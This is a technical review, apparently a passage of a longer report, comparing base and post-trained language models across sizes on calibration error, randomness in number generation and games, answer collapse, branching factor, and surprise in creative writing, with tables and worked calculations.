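An overconfident model's ECE can't exceed its error rate, so the smaller rise in ECE for larger models in the table does not yet show that post-training harms their calibration less. The smaller aligned Gemma 3 gets 42% of the questions wrong, so its ECE could be up to about 0.42. The larger one gets 26% wrong, so its ECE would be only about 0.26 even if it had full confidence in every answer.

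Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe calculating the ECE from the model's confidence in all four options of every question, which would lower this ceiling to half the error rate. For a fully confident model, the chosen option has a gap equal to the error rate and a weight of one quarter, so it contributes a quarter of the error rate. The other three options have zero confidence, but each is correct in a third of the cases where the model errs, so together they contribute another quarter. The smaller Gemma's ECE could then be no higher than about 0.21, but the published value is 0.421, almost exactly its error rate of 0.419. The published values therefore fit a calculation based only on the chosen answer, and the full error rate is the right ceiling.

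Dividing each aligned model's ECE by its error rate, a step that the paper does not take, gives the following.

| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 | 1.01 | 0.96 |

A ratio of 1 means that the model is fully confident in every answer, and a ratio of 0.5 means that its average confidence falls short of 100% by about half its error rate. The larger Llama, for example, is wrong on about 21% of the questions, but its average confidence is around 90%, only about 10 points short of 100%. The smaller Gemma's ratio can slightly exceed 1 because a few groups of its answers may be underconfident.

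The ratios barely change with model size but differ widely between families. This suggests that the improvement in points comes mostly from the larger models' greater accuracy rather than from greater resistance to overconfidence. With so few questions, the tiny fall in Llama's ratio could easily be chance, and the falls in the ratios for Qwen3 and Gemma 3 are small compared with the halving in points.

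The ratios describe only the aligned models. Subtracting each base model's ratio would be unreliable here, because the ceiling applies only to overconfidence and a base model can err in either direction. Chance also inflates the ratios of the larger base models most, because a random ECE of 0.05 is a bigger share of a small error rate. The subtraction would make the tax appear to shrink more, from 0.88 to 0.58 in Gemma 3, for example. A test with thousands of questions would show how much of the difference is real.

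GPT-4's ECE of 0.074 is well below Gemma's 0.245, but it is large relative to the highest ECE GPT-4 could have had. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on the whole of MMLU, so if the subset was about equally hard, that maximum was only about 0.14. GPT-4 would then be at a little over half of its maximum, close to the two Llama models. If OpenAI instead scored all four options, as in its plots, the maximum would be half as high and GPT-4 would be at or near it.

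### Measures that have no accuracy ceiling

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also measured the models' confidence in three ways. For P(True), a measure from Kadavath and colleagues, they showed the model a question with a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and read the probability of the token "true". For the other two, they asked the model for a percentage or for one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", which they converted to numbers between 0 and 1.

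In each case they asked about all four options separately. Exactly one of the four is right, so a model that was fully confident that every option was right would have an ECE of 0.75, however accurate it was. A larger model therefore gets no automatic advantage. The table compares the tax, which is the ECE that post-training and the chat template add, under each measure.

| Family and sizes | Answer probabilities | P(True) | Stated percentage | Stated phrase |
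|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 → 70 billion | 0.100 → 0.052 | 0.042 → 0.086 | 0.165 → 0.240 | 0.125 → 0.177 |
| Qwen3, 4 → 30 billion | 0.199 → 0.098 | 0.051 → 0.061 | 0.200 → 0.272 | 0.132 → 0.209 |
| Gemma 3, 4 → 27 billion | 0.360 → 0.143 | 0.634 → 0.275 | 0.257 → 0.156 | 0.203 → 0.120 |

In Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, the alignment tax instead grows with model size on all three measures, though Qwen3's increase on P(True) is too small to mean much. In Gemma 3, the tax shrinks with size on every measure.

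For Llama's stated percentages, the aligned model's calibration improves with size, but the alignment tax grows because the base model improves more. The aligned model's ECE falls from 0.513 at 8 billion parameters to 0.414 at 70 billion, while the base model's falls from 0.348 to 0.173. In Qwen3, the aligned model's ECE rises slightly with size, from 0.654 to 0.676, while the base model's falls.

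The prompt for these measures presents each option as an answer the assistant has already given, including the three wrong ones, which it might never have chosen. A high figure may therefore partly reflect a tendency to stand by whatever appears in the assistant's turn. In ordinary use, people ask an assistant about answers it actually produced, as Tian and colleagues did.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested for that tendency by moving the same answer into the user's message and asking again. Confidence fell in every aligned model, by an average of 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 for stated percentages and 27 for phrases. They call the difference an ownership bias. Sycophancy, the well-documented tendency of assistants to agree with their users, would have had the opposite effect. The models' total confidence across the four options should be 100%. Depending on the measure, it averaged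 between 198% and 315% for answers in the assistant's turn and between 135% and 243% for answers from the user.

The bias accounts for part of the increase in added ECE with model size. With the answer in the user's message, the added ECE for P(True) in Qwen3 falls with size, from 0.049 to 0.016, instead of rising as it did before. Both Llama models become slightly better calibrated than their base models on that measure. For stated percentages, though, Llama's added ECE still rises with size, from 0.089 to 0.220. A large model can therefore lose more calibration than a small one from the same family, but on this evidence the result depends on the family and on how the question is asked.

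### Evidence from many more models

Two sizes per family are weak evidence of a trend, especially when the only test is multiple-choice exams. Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama-family models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used open questions, from trivia to competition-level mathematics, and asked for answers as a word or phrase, a full sentence, or step-by-step reasoning. Each prompt contained five worked examples. They measured confidence from 50 sampled responses to each question.

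Nearly all base models, including models with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered without step-by-step reasoning. Calibration did not improve noticeably with size. Kadavath and colleagues, by contrast, found that larger base models were better calibrated on multiple-choice tests. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute that earlier trend to other notions of calibration. The baseline for measuring how much alignment harms calibration therefore depends on the kind of question.

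Aligned models were often miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence. To look for an effect of scale, Nakkiran and colleagues plotted each model's calibration error against its accuracy, and drew a line showing the error of a model that puts all its probability on a single answer. That line falls as accuracy rises, and among the overconfident models, calibration error had little relation to accuracy beyond this decline. More capable models had lower calibration errors because they gave fewer wrong answers to be overconfident about.

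This agrees with the nearly constant ratios for Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma, and it comes from different questions, a different measure of confidence and many more models. But it is only indirect evidence of how the tax changes with size. The plot uses accuracy as a stand-in for scale, because developers often disclose little about training. It also mixes families trained in different ways, so differences between families could hide a strong effect of size within one. The base models' errors were small and showed no trend, so subtracting them would probably leave the pattern much the same.

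Step-by-step reasoning changes the direction of the calibration error. Base models that reasoned step by step on mathematics problems were underconfident. Across 50 attempts at a grade-school problem, the most common answer was almost always right, but it often had only a modest lead over the other answers. Aligned models were also underconfident on the grade-school problems, but they were overconfident on harder ones. Post-training therefore usually makes models overconfident in their direct answers, but this effect isn't universal.

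### Which stage of post-training does the damage

Nakkiran and colleagues could separate the training stages for one family by comparing the base model Mistral-7B with a version that had gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and another that had gone through SFT and then direct preference optimization (DPO). The SFT model's calibration stayed fairly close to the base model's, while the DPO model's was much worse, which fits their theory.

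The comparison is clean but covers only one 7-billion-parameter model and one training recipe, so it can't show whether the contrast holds at larger sizes. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also cite contrary evidence on SFT, a 2023 analysis by Zhu and colleagues that identified instruction tuning and synthetic training data as primary causes of miscalibration. The two results may be compatible, because the theory predicts that calibration is preserved only on questions that resemble the training data, and synthetic data may not closely resemble real questions and answers.

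The effect of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on calibration is harder to assess, because the six pairs compare base models only with finished assistants, and the Mistral versions had no RLVR stage. In theory, the effect should depend on the model's starting point.

In a hypothetical example, a model's most common answer to easy problems appears in 70% of its attempts and is right 95% of the time. If training raises that frequency to 90% without changing accuracy, the model's underconfidence shrinks from 25 points to 5. On hard problems, the most common answer appears in 50% of attempts and is right 50% of the time, so the model starts out calibrated. If training raises the frequency to 80% but accuracy only to 55%, the model becomes overconfident by 25 points. The same training can therefore reduce underconfidence on easy problems and create overconfidence on hard ones,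 and an average over both could hide the harm. This difference between easy and hard problems would fit the contrast that Nakkiran and colleagues saw in aligned models.

### How well the repairs work

A temperature correction is the simplest fix, but it works only if the confidence figures still vary. Tian and colleagues fitted the best temperature for each model, test and method. For GPT-4's sampled answers, this lowered the ECE only from 0.219 to 0.165 on SciQ and from 0.445 to 0.334 on TruthfulQA. Part of the reason is that when all ten samples agree, the estimated confidence is 100%, and raising 1 to any power still gives 1. Someone who can see the token probabilities, as Kadavath and colleagues could, can base the correction on finer differences in confidence.

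Correction worked better on stated confidence. When GPT-4 gave one guess per question, the temperature correction reduced its ECE from 0.201 to 0.084 on SciQ and from 0.350 to 0.156 on TruthfulQA. Both corrections need a set of questions with known answers, and a temperature that suits one kind of question may not suit another.

Presenting the answer as the user's own requires no retraining or known answers. Here are the average ECEs across the six models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested.

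| Measure | Base model | Aligned, answer in the assistant's turn | Aligned, answer in the user's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.096 | 0.288 | 0.190 |
| Stated percentage | 0.393 | 0.608 | 0.429 |
| Stated phrase | 0.340 | 0.501 | 0.240 |

The change removes about half of the calibration error that alignment adds to P(True) and most of what it adds to stated percentages. For phrases, the aligned models end up better calibrated than the base models. But an average error of 0.429 is still very poor, and base models state percentages badly, so matching them is not much of an achievement. The results also vary widely between models. The ECE for P(True) in the 70-billion-parameter Llama falls to 0.022, about the same as in its base model, while the 4-billion-parameter Gemma remains at 0.403, compared with 0.021 for its base model.

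The method also helped on grade-school mathematics, TruthfulQA and MMLU questions without listed options. Its effect did not change consistently with size. On the mathematics problems, it lowered the ECE for P(True) by 0.294 in the smaller Qwen3 and 0.011 in the larger one, but by 0.150 in the smaller Llama and 0.248 in the larger one. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on MMLU, where presenting answers as the user's lowered its ECE by 0.077 for P(True), 0.087 for percentages and 0.113 for phrases. At least one recent commercial model therefore still has the bias. How much calibration GPT-5.2 lost in post-training is unknown, because measuring that would require comparing it with its base model.

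Other repairs change the training. Leng and colleagues showed that reward models favor stated confidence whether or not the answer is good, and they correct the reward used in RLHF. Xiao and colleagues (2025), cited by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, propose a calibration-aware form of fine-tuning for models that are already aligned.

Developers could also reward calibration directly. Suppose a model states a confidence *c* in an answer that has a probability *p* of being right, and the reward subtracts the squared distance between *c* and the outcome. The expected penalty is

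$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2$$

which is smallest when *c* equals *p*. An exaggerated confidence then costs the model reward, whereas an ordinary right/wrong reward ignores the stated figure. Nothing in this argument depends on model size, so a persistent tax in large models would reflect what developers choose to reward and need not be a price of alignment as such. It does depend on the model being able to estimate *p*, and on the training questions resembling the ones that users later ask.

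The base model can serve as a reference for correcting the calibration of its aligned version. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) does this after training, without changing the aligned model's parameters. According to the paper, better calibration may lead users to trust answers that are still wrong. The method suits open models released in both versions, but for most commercial models only the developer has the base model and could apply it.

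## Randomness and variety in base and aligned models of different sizes

A model asked for a random number should ideally give every option equal probability, so researchers can measure variety without judging the quality of the answers. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, used tasks of this kind to compare Meta's 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base models with four aligned versions of each. One version is Meta's own assistant, Llama-Instruct. The other three were trained with the Tülu 3 recipe, one stopping after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), one after direct preference optimization (DPO), and one after the final stage, reinforcement learning. Because the same recipes appear at both sizes, we can calculate each recipe's alignment tax and see how it changes with model size.

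### One random number at a time

In the first task, West and Potts had each model generate random integers from 0 to 10, one per request, until they had 1,500 valid answers. If the choices were uniformly random, each of the 11 numbers would appear about 136 times. The aligned models strongly favored 7, which people also tend to pick, and Llama-Instruct chose it most of the time. The base models also chose 7 more often than any other number, but by a much smaller margin, so alignment seems to have amplified an existing preference.

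The distance from a fair source is Pearson's chi-squared statistic,

$$\chi^2 = \sum_i \frac{(O_i - E_i)^2}{E_i}$$

where *O* is how often a number came up and *E* is how often it should have. A fair source of 11 numbers scores 10 on average. A model that answered 7 half the time and split the rest evenly would score about 3,040 over 1,500 answers. The aligned models scored roughly ten times as high as their base models, or higher still, and the SFT version came closest to uniform among the four.

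Every 70-billion-parameter model, base or aligned, was further from a uniform distribution than its 8-billion-parameter counterpart. If an aligned model is about ten times as far from uniform as its base model at both sizes, the absolute gap between them is larger at 70 billion parameters.

West and Potts raised the temperature of each aligned 8-billion-parameter model, up to 3, until its next-token probabilities had at least as much entropy as the base model's. The numbers the aligned models generated were still less uniform than the base model's, apparently because much of the added randomness went to tokens that weren't valid answers. Post-training must therefore have done more than lower the temperature.

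In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) found a similar loss in three model families at 7 or 8 billion parameters. They told each model which distribution to draw from, such as one option 70% of the time and another 30%, and measured how much probability would have to move for 200 draws to match the target. Averaged over five targets, this distance rose from 0.19 in the base model to 0.34 in the aligned one for Llama 3.1, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral, and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5. They also tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, which answered 42 to 78% of requests for a number from 1 to 100. When the prompt ruled out 42, it answered 37 52% of the time. Jang and colleagues say that a matched comparison at 70 billion parameters or more would strengthen their case, and West and Potts provide one for uniform targets.

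A base model's score on a single prompt depends partly on the wording, however, and so does any tax calculated from it. In *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) asked models for random choices, such as a die roll or a prime number under 50, in 100 different wordings. The base models' preferences changed with the wording, with one phrasing producing a peak at 7, for example, and another a peak at 1. After SFT, all the wordings produced nearly the same distribution. West and Potts used one basic wording per task, with small changes for the base models.

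### Games against an opponent that sees the probabilities

Unpredictability helps in games where an opponent can exploit a habit. West and Potts had each model play 500 ten-round games of rock-paper-scissors against a program that was given the probabilities of the model's next move. The program always played whatever beat the most likely move. If a model gives rock 60%, paper 30% and scissors 10%, the program plays paper, and the model loses 60% of the time and wins 10%. Its net score, wins minus losses in percentage points, is −50. A model that chooses each move with equal probability scores zero on average against any opponent.

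In hide-and-seek, the model picks a hiding place each round and the program searches the place the model is most likely to pick. A perfectly random player would escape six times out of seven, for a net score of 71.4.

Both base models outscored all their aligned versions in both games. The table shows each aligned model's alignment tax, which is its base model's net score minus its own.

| Aligned version | Rock-paper-scissors, 8 → 70 billion | Hide-and-seek, 8 → 70 billion |
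|---|---|---|
| Tülu, SFT only | 3.8 → 6.3 | 52.0 → 44.8 |
| Tülu, SFT and DPO | 13.3 → 19.0 | 83.8 → 81.2 |
| Tülu, full recipe | 18.5 → 18.6 | 89.0 → 84.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | 15.3 → 35.1 | 46.8 → 89.0 |

Llama-Instruct's tax roughly doubles with model size in both games. The base model's score improves from −21.6 to −15.0 in rock-paper-scissors and from 33.8 to 51.0 in hide-and-seek, while Llama-Instruct's worsens from −36.9 to −50.1 and from −13.0 to −38.0. At 70 billion parameters, the program found Llama-Instruct's hiding place in 69% of rounds and the base model's in 24.5%.

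With the full Tülu recipe, by contrast, the gap between the base and aligned models on rock-paper-scissors barely changes with size. The aligned model's score improves from −40.1 to −33.6, but the base model improves by almost exactly the same amount. Someone who tested only the aligned models might therefore wrongly conclude that the problem fades with size.

With 5,000 rounds per model, the change in a rock-paper-scissors tax has a standard error of about 2.4 points if the rounds are independent. The true error is probably larger because the models could see earlier rounds. Llama-Instruct's increase of 19.8 points is still far too large to be chance, but the SFT version's increase of 2.5 points could easily be due to chance.

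A ceiling explained much of the apparent improvement in calibration, but it doesn't explain these trends. The lowest possible net score is −100, so the larger base model's score can fall slightly further. As a share of the maximum possible loss, Llama-Instruct's tax still rises, from 20% to 41% in rock-paper-scissors and from 35% to 59% in hide-and-seek. The full Tülu recipe's tax still falls, from 24% to 22% in rock-paper-scissors and from 67% to 56% in hide-and-seek.

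West and Potts traced the rock-paper-scissors losses to how strongly each model favored its top move. The base models tended to give that move a probability of about 50%, but the larger Llama-Instruct sometimes became almost completely predictable. Aligned models also favored one move more heavily after a win or a tie than after a loss, as people often do. The base models didn't do this consistently.

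Since all four versions at each size start from the same base model, the difference in slope between Meta's recipe and Tülu's must come from post-training. Meta may have trained its larger model more heavily, or its data may have changed a large model more thoroughly. Either explanation fits the results of the games, but those results are evidence against any general rule that larger models lose less variety.

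### Why large aligned models looked better at number sequences

In another task, each model wrote ten random integers from 0 to 10 in a single answer, so each number could depend on the earlier ones. The chi-squared scores are below (lower is better), with the tax in parentheses.

| Version | 8 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 13.9 | 29.2 |
| Tülu, SFT only | 52.3 (38.4) | 21.8 (−7.4) |
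| Tülu, SFT and DPO | 100.8 (86.9) | 22.9 (−6.3) |
| Tülu, full recipe | 129.1 (115.2) | 18.3 (−10.9) |
| Llama-Instruct | 115.1 (101.2) | 43.6 (14.4) |

The alignment tax falls sharply with model size for every training recipe, and at 70 billion parameters all three Tülu versions are closer to uniform than the base model. On these figures alone, increasing model size seems to remove the problem.

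But chi-squared depends only on how often each number appears overall, and a model can even out those totals by avoiding repeats. A sequence of ten different numbers leaves out one of the 11 options, so no number fills more than a tenth of the places, which is close to its fair share of an eleventh. If the missing number varies at random, the expected chi-squared score is 1. A model that avoids repeats can therefore score better than a truly random source, which averages 10 because some numbers come up several times by luck.

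Ten independent draws from 11 numbers have a 0.15% chance of all being different, and on average about three of them repeat an earlier number. Three repeats was the most common result for both base models, as it was for an ordinary random number generator. For every aligned model, the most common result was no repeats. If a model never repeats, its first nine numbers leave only two candidates for the tenth.

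Most of the aligned models also favored particular numbers at particular positions in the sequence, although the SFT versions did so much less. West and Potts found that the 70-billion-parameter base model came closest to the number of repeats expected by chance, followed by the SFT version and then the others. At that size, the three Tülu versions therefore did better than the base model on overall frequencies but worse on repeats, which are the better test of whether each number is independent of the last.

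### One answer or many to factual questions

The loss of randomness matters more if it extends to the questions people usually ask, since ordinary software can generate random numbers. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) sampled ten answers to each of 200 TruthfulQA questions and grouped similar answers. All ten fell into one group on 1.0% of questions for the base version of Qwen3-14B and 28.5% for the aligned version. The average number of groups per question dropped from 9.26 to 3.58.

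Smaller aligned models from other families collapsed far less often, at rates of 5.5% for Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters and 1.0% for Mistral with 7 billion. Liu takes this as evidence that severity varies with both family and scale, but the comparison can't isolate scale because Qwen3-14B also differs from the other models in its pretraining data, post-training data and methods, any of which could also explain its higher rate.

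Among the smaller models, the collapse rate doesn't rise with size. The 3-billion-parameter Llama collapsed more often than the 7-billion-parameter Mistral. Two aligned models of nearly equal size, Zephyr at 7 billion and Tülu 3 at 8 billion, had rates of 4.0% and 0.5%, although both of their base models were at zero. That gap is only about seven questions, but it suggests that training recipes affect the rate. Running the base and aligned versions of a smaller Qwen3 model on the same questions would be a much better test of the effect of size.

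The grouping method also affects the result. Liu's main measure ignores meaning and puts two answers in the same group if they share at least 40% of their pairs of adjacent characters. Short answers meet this threshold more easily, and Liu limited answers to 40 tokens. In a check on 50 questions, raising the limit to 200 tokens lowered the aligned Qwen model's rate from 32% to 8%.

Measures based on meaning give different results. When Liu used models trained to judge whether one statement implies another, Qwen's answers fell into a single group for only 6% to 9% of the 200 questions. Embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers, gave much higher rates. On 50 questions, two embedding models gave rates of 78% and 92% for the aligned Mistral, whose rate by spelling was 1.0%. The fall in variety within the Qwen pair is probably real, since both versions were tested with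 the same measure and length limit, but the ranking of model families is much less reliable.

### Does collapse follow alignment or size?

Ahmed and Elafifi (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale*, considered size and alignment as rival explanations for collapse. They studied a form of voting in which a model answers the same question many times and a program groups the answers, then returns one from the largest group. Voting improved accuracy on mathematics problems, where the answers differed, but barely helped with open requests such as brainstorming.

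To find out why, they used embeddings to group answers to 120 open requests by meaning, then measured the share of answers in the largest group. The median share was 0.38 for the base version of Qwen2.5-3B and 0.97 for the aligned version. It was 1.00 for the aligned 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, so they concluded that the loss of variety is associated with alignment rather than model size.

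The 3-billion-parameter pair is good evidence that post-training reduces variety, though the comparison has two flaws. The measure counts answers as alike if they follow the same template, even when their content differs. The two figures may also come from different numbers of samples. With the stated eight answers per request, a median share has to be a multiple of 1/16, which 0.97 is not. But 0.97 does match 62 out of 64, and the main experiment drew 64 answers. Neither flaw seems large enough to explain such a wide gap.

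The evidence about size is much weaker. The larger model answered only 20 requests, and Ahmed and Elafifi call the result suggestive. They didn't test its base version, so the result doesn't show how much variety alignment removed. The share also can't exceed 1, and the smaller model's is already so close to 1 that the larger model could hardly look more collapsed. Still, the result suggests that variety doesn't return by 7 billion parameters.

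They also tested whether a higher temperature would give the 3-billion-parameter aligned model more useful variety. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers from 1 to 10. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 lowered the score of a single answer by 0.81 points. Voting recovered 0.17 points, too little to distinguish from zero, so the result was still 0.64 points worse than a single answer at temperature 1.

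The base model's answers were more varied than the aligned model's but scored up to 2.23 points lower, perhaps partly because they lacked an assistant's formatting. So at this size, much of the variety that alignment removes may consist of poor answers. With a larger base model, alignment may remove more good answers. West and Potts used only 70-billion-parameter models in their poetry contest because these were much better at the task.

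### The branching factor

Another way to measure variety is to look at how many choices a model has at each step as it writes. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, call this number the branching factor and define it as

$$B = \exp\!\left(\frac{H}{N}\right)$$

where *H* is the entropy of the model's whole output and *N* is its length in tokens. A model that always chooses among four equally likely tokens has a branching factor of 4, and one that is always certain has a branching factor of 1. Small differences compound over a text. Over ten tokens, a branching factor of 2 corresponds to 1,024 equally likely outputs, and a factor of 1.2 to about six.

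Alignment typically made the branching factor 2 to 5 times smaller on tasks that included exam questions, news writing and stories. The drop was largest at the start of an answer, where the branching factor could fall from about 12 to 1.2. In both base and aligned models, the branching factor also usually declined as the text went on, because each new token narrows what can plausibly follow.

Yang and colleagues also ranked the influences on the branching factor in the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. Alignment mattered far more than model size (8 or 13 billion parameters versus 70 billion), model generation or the amount of information in the prompt. The ranking compares average effects, so it doesn't show whether alignment removes more variety from a large model than from a small one.

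In some of their other results, on science questions at a temperature of 0.6, alignment lowered the branching factor from 1.35 to 1.31 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 1.31 to 1.28 in a 70-billion-parameter one. The two drops are about the same size, given a sampling error of around 0.01. However, the 8B and 70B models come from slightly different Llama releases, and questions with one right answer leave little variety for alignment to remove, especially at a low temperature.

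Story writing has more variety for alignment to remove. In the open model family OLMo 2, SFT lowered the branching factor by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5% at 7 billion parameters. At 13 billion, the reductions were 14.9% and 25.6%. The total loss was smaller in the larger model, at roughly 40% compared with 54% to 63%, depending on whether the DPO figure is relative to the SFT model or the base model. However, this comparison covers only one family and two sizes that are close together, and the test used only 11 story plots.

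A low branching factor can also be useful when a question has one right answer, because it can keep the model from straying to a wrong one. On science questions, this benefit was greater in the larger model. When Yang and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.6 to 1 and stopped excluding unlikely tokens, accuracy fell by 17.0 points in the 8-billion-parameter base model and by 12.5 in its aligned version. At 70 billion parameters, it fell by 14.5 points in the base model but only 2.6 in the aligned one.

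In another experiment, whenever a 70-billion-parameter base model was unsure of its next word, an aligned 8-billion-parameter model supplied one. Most of these substitutions came early in the answer, and they reduced the large model's branching factor. The narrow range of answers typical of an assistant therefore already seems to exist in the large base model, and a few words from a much smaller model are enough to bring it out.

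The branching factor counts different wordings of the same idea as variety, so a model could keep a fairly high branching factor while making the same point every time. It is also useful mainly for comparing models in the same family, because models that divide text into tokens differently have different branching factors even if their writing is equally varied.

### What paired comparisons at two sizes can establish

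In West and Potts's games, all four recipes still have a positive tax at 70 billion parameters. Comparing these results with those from the 8-billion-parameter pairs shows whether the tax grew or shrank between the two sizes, if the change is larger than the noise.

Llama-Instruct's tax in rock-paper-scissors rises by 19.8 points, to about 35, as the model becomes almost nine times as large, but two sizes are too few to establish the shape of the trend. If another such increase in size added as much, the tax would reach about 55 points at around 600 billion parameters. Both measurements would also fit a tax that had already leveled off at 35 points, or one that had peaked between the two sizes and begun to fall.

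They also can't separate the effect of size from that of anything else that changed with it. The Tülu models come close to a fair test, but each size was trained partly on preference data that included its own answers. Meta may also have adjusted its training recipe for each size. Since base models are so sensitive to wording, part of a change in the tax could come from how well one prompt suits each base model. Using many wordings, as Samanta and colleagues did, would reduce that risk.

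Lambert and colleagues also released their Tülu models at a third size, 405 billion parameters. Anyone with enough computing power could run the same games on those models to see whether the full recipe's tax in rock-paper-scissors stays near 18.5 points.

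## Creative writing and style in base and aligned models of different sizes

Stories and poems have no single right answer, and readers expect some surprise in them, so a loss of variety may matter more there than in factual questions. The branching factor measures how much variety a model has, but not how much good writing needs. Peiqi Sui, a researcher in McGill University's English department, uses professional authors as the benchmark in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*. The study covers 28 open models, counting base, aligned and reasoning versions separately. Of these, only the OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Gemma 3 series come in several sizes.

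### Measuring surprise in a story

Sui used short stories that *The New Yorker* published between 2010 and 2019, and Tell-Me-A-Story, a collection that skilled writers produced in workshops. At each sentence, a model received the story up to that point and wrote a continuation with the same number of tokens as the author's next sentence. The same model then scored both versions. For each model, this gave about 9,000 pairs from the magazine stories and 23,000 from the workshop stories.

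The score is the average surprise per token,

$$s = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(t_i \mid \text{story so far})$$

where *n* is the number of tokens and *P* is the probability the model gave to each one. If a model gives every token of its own sentence a probability of 1/3, the surprise is log 3, or 1.10. If it gives every token of the author's sentence 1/11, the surprise is 2.40. The main measure is the author's surprise divided by the model's, here 2.18. A ratio of 1 would mean that the author is no less predictable than the model.

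Those invented figures are close to the real ones for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model. Post-training lowers the surprise of the model's own sentences to 0.91 and raises that of the authors' sentences to about 2.7, so the ratio rises to 3.02 in the aligned version. The alignment tax is the aligned model's ratio minus the base model's.

Here are the results for the *New Yorker* stories. The OLMo taxes at the smallest and largest sizes are the medians across stories that Sui reports, which can differ by a hundredth or two from the difference between the two ratios. The other taxes are simply that difference.

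| Series | Size | Ratio, base → aligned | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 7 billion | 2.18 → 3.02 | 0.83 |
| | 13 billion | 2.19 → 2.50 | 0.31 |
| | 32 billion | 2.15 → 2.32 | 0.16 |
| OLMo 3 | 7 billion | 2.20 → 3.33 | 1.12 |
| | 32 billion | 2.16 → 3.00 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | 2.21 → 3.92 | 1.71 |
| | 12 billion | 2.16 → 3.27 | 1.11 |
| | 27 billion | 2.34 → 3.61 | 1.27 |

On this measure, the base models' distance from human writing hardly changes with size. Their ratio changes by at most 0.13 between the smallest and largest model in a series, and in Gemma 3 the largest model is further from human writing than the smallest.

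The tax shrinks fivefold in OLMo 2, to a level that few readers would notice if only the ratio mattered. In OLMo 3 and Gemma 3 it falls by only about a quarter and stays large. The pattern is similar for the workshop stories, where the tax falls from about 1.1 to 0.3 in OLMo 2, from 1.4 to 0.9 in OLMo 3 and from 1.7 to 1.3 in Gemma 3.

Sui describes the shrinkage as monotonic, but in Gemma 3 the tax rises again between 12 and 27 billion parameters on both sets of stories. Sui concedes that the aligned Gemma's ratio dips at the middle sizes, and defends only the overall fall in the tax from the smallest model to the largest. OLMo 3 also comes in reasoning versions, trained to work through a problem before answering. Their ratio is 2.76 at 7 billion parameters and 2.78 at 32 billion, so their tax rises from about 0.56 to 0.62. This is the only reasoning series with two sizes, and it shows no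 reduction in the tax.

As with calibration, the training recipe can matter more than size. The largest Gemma 3 has a bigger tax than the smallest OLMo 2. Sui suspects that Gemma's rigidity comes partly from knowledge distillation, in which a model learns from another model's outputs. Two other models show almost no tax. After post-training, the ratio goes from 2.17 to 2.13 in Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and from 2.13 to 2.08 in Mistral Small with 24 billion, and their sentences become slightly less predictable. Each appears at only one size, so these results can't show how the tax changes with size, but they are good evidence that it is avoidable.

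Sui's test may miss much of Llama's alignment tax, because it gave every model plain story text without the chat template. That keeps the comparison with base models fair, but people mostly use aligned models with the template. In the calibration tests, the two Llama 3.1 models were the only ones in which the template did about as much harm as post-training itself. West and Potts used each model's own prompt format and found that the same 8-billion-parameter Llama assistant was far more predictable than its base model.

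### What remains when the ratio is taken apart

A ratio of two surprises can rise because the model writes more predictable sentences or because human sentences become less predictable to it. Only the first is a loss of variety, and Sui also reports the surprise of the models' own sentences, which isolates this loss. Post-training lowers this figure by 18% in the smallest OLMo 2 and 7% in the largest, by 22% and 19% in OLMo 3, and by 33% and 25% in Gemma 3. The loss still shrinks with size in all three series, though only slightly in OLMo 3, and the middle size of Gemma 3 now fits this trend, at 27%.

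These losses are much smaller than the drops in branching factor that Yang and colleagues reported for OLMo 2, which were at least 54% at 7 billion parameters and roughly 40% at 13 billion. Converted to a branching factor, Sui's figures imply drops of 18% and 8%. Most of the gap probably comes from a difference between the tests. Yang and colleagues found that alignment narrows a model's choices most at the start of an answer, whereas Sui's models write one sentence of a story that an author has already begun. A long stretch of human prose may keep an aligned model closer to its base model than a bare request for a story would.

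The size of the gap between models and authors is less certain than the trend. A model tends to assign high probability to its own sentences because it has just chosen them. Sui checked for this by having a separate model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama assistant, score sentences from four other aligned models. The authors' sentences were still more surprising, but only by a factor of 1.02 to 1.16, compared with about 3 to 4 when each model did its own scoring, so most of the apparent gap came from the models' familiarity with their own sentences. Sui didn't rescore any base models, so nobody knows how much of the alignment tax in the ratio would remain with an outside scorer.

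Partly for this reason, Sui puts more weight on two measures of how much a sentence depends on the story before it. **Pointwise mutual information (PMI)** is the average amount by which the preceding story raises the log-probability of each token, compared with showing the model the sentence alone. For example, a token with a probability of 20% given the story and 5% without it adds log 4, or 1.39. Authors' sentences score lower than models' sentences for all 28 models, so the models' sentences depend more on the preceding story. This gap largely persisted under the outside scorer. On the *New Yorker* stories, the authors scored 1.31 and the four models scored between 1.73 and 1.93.

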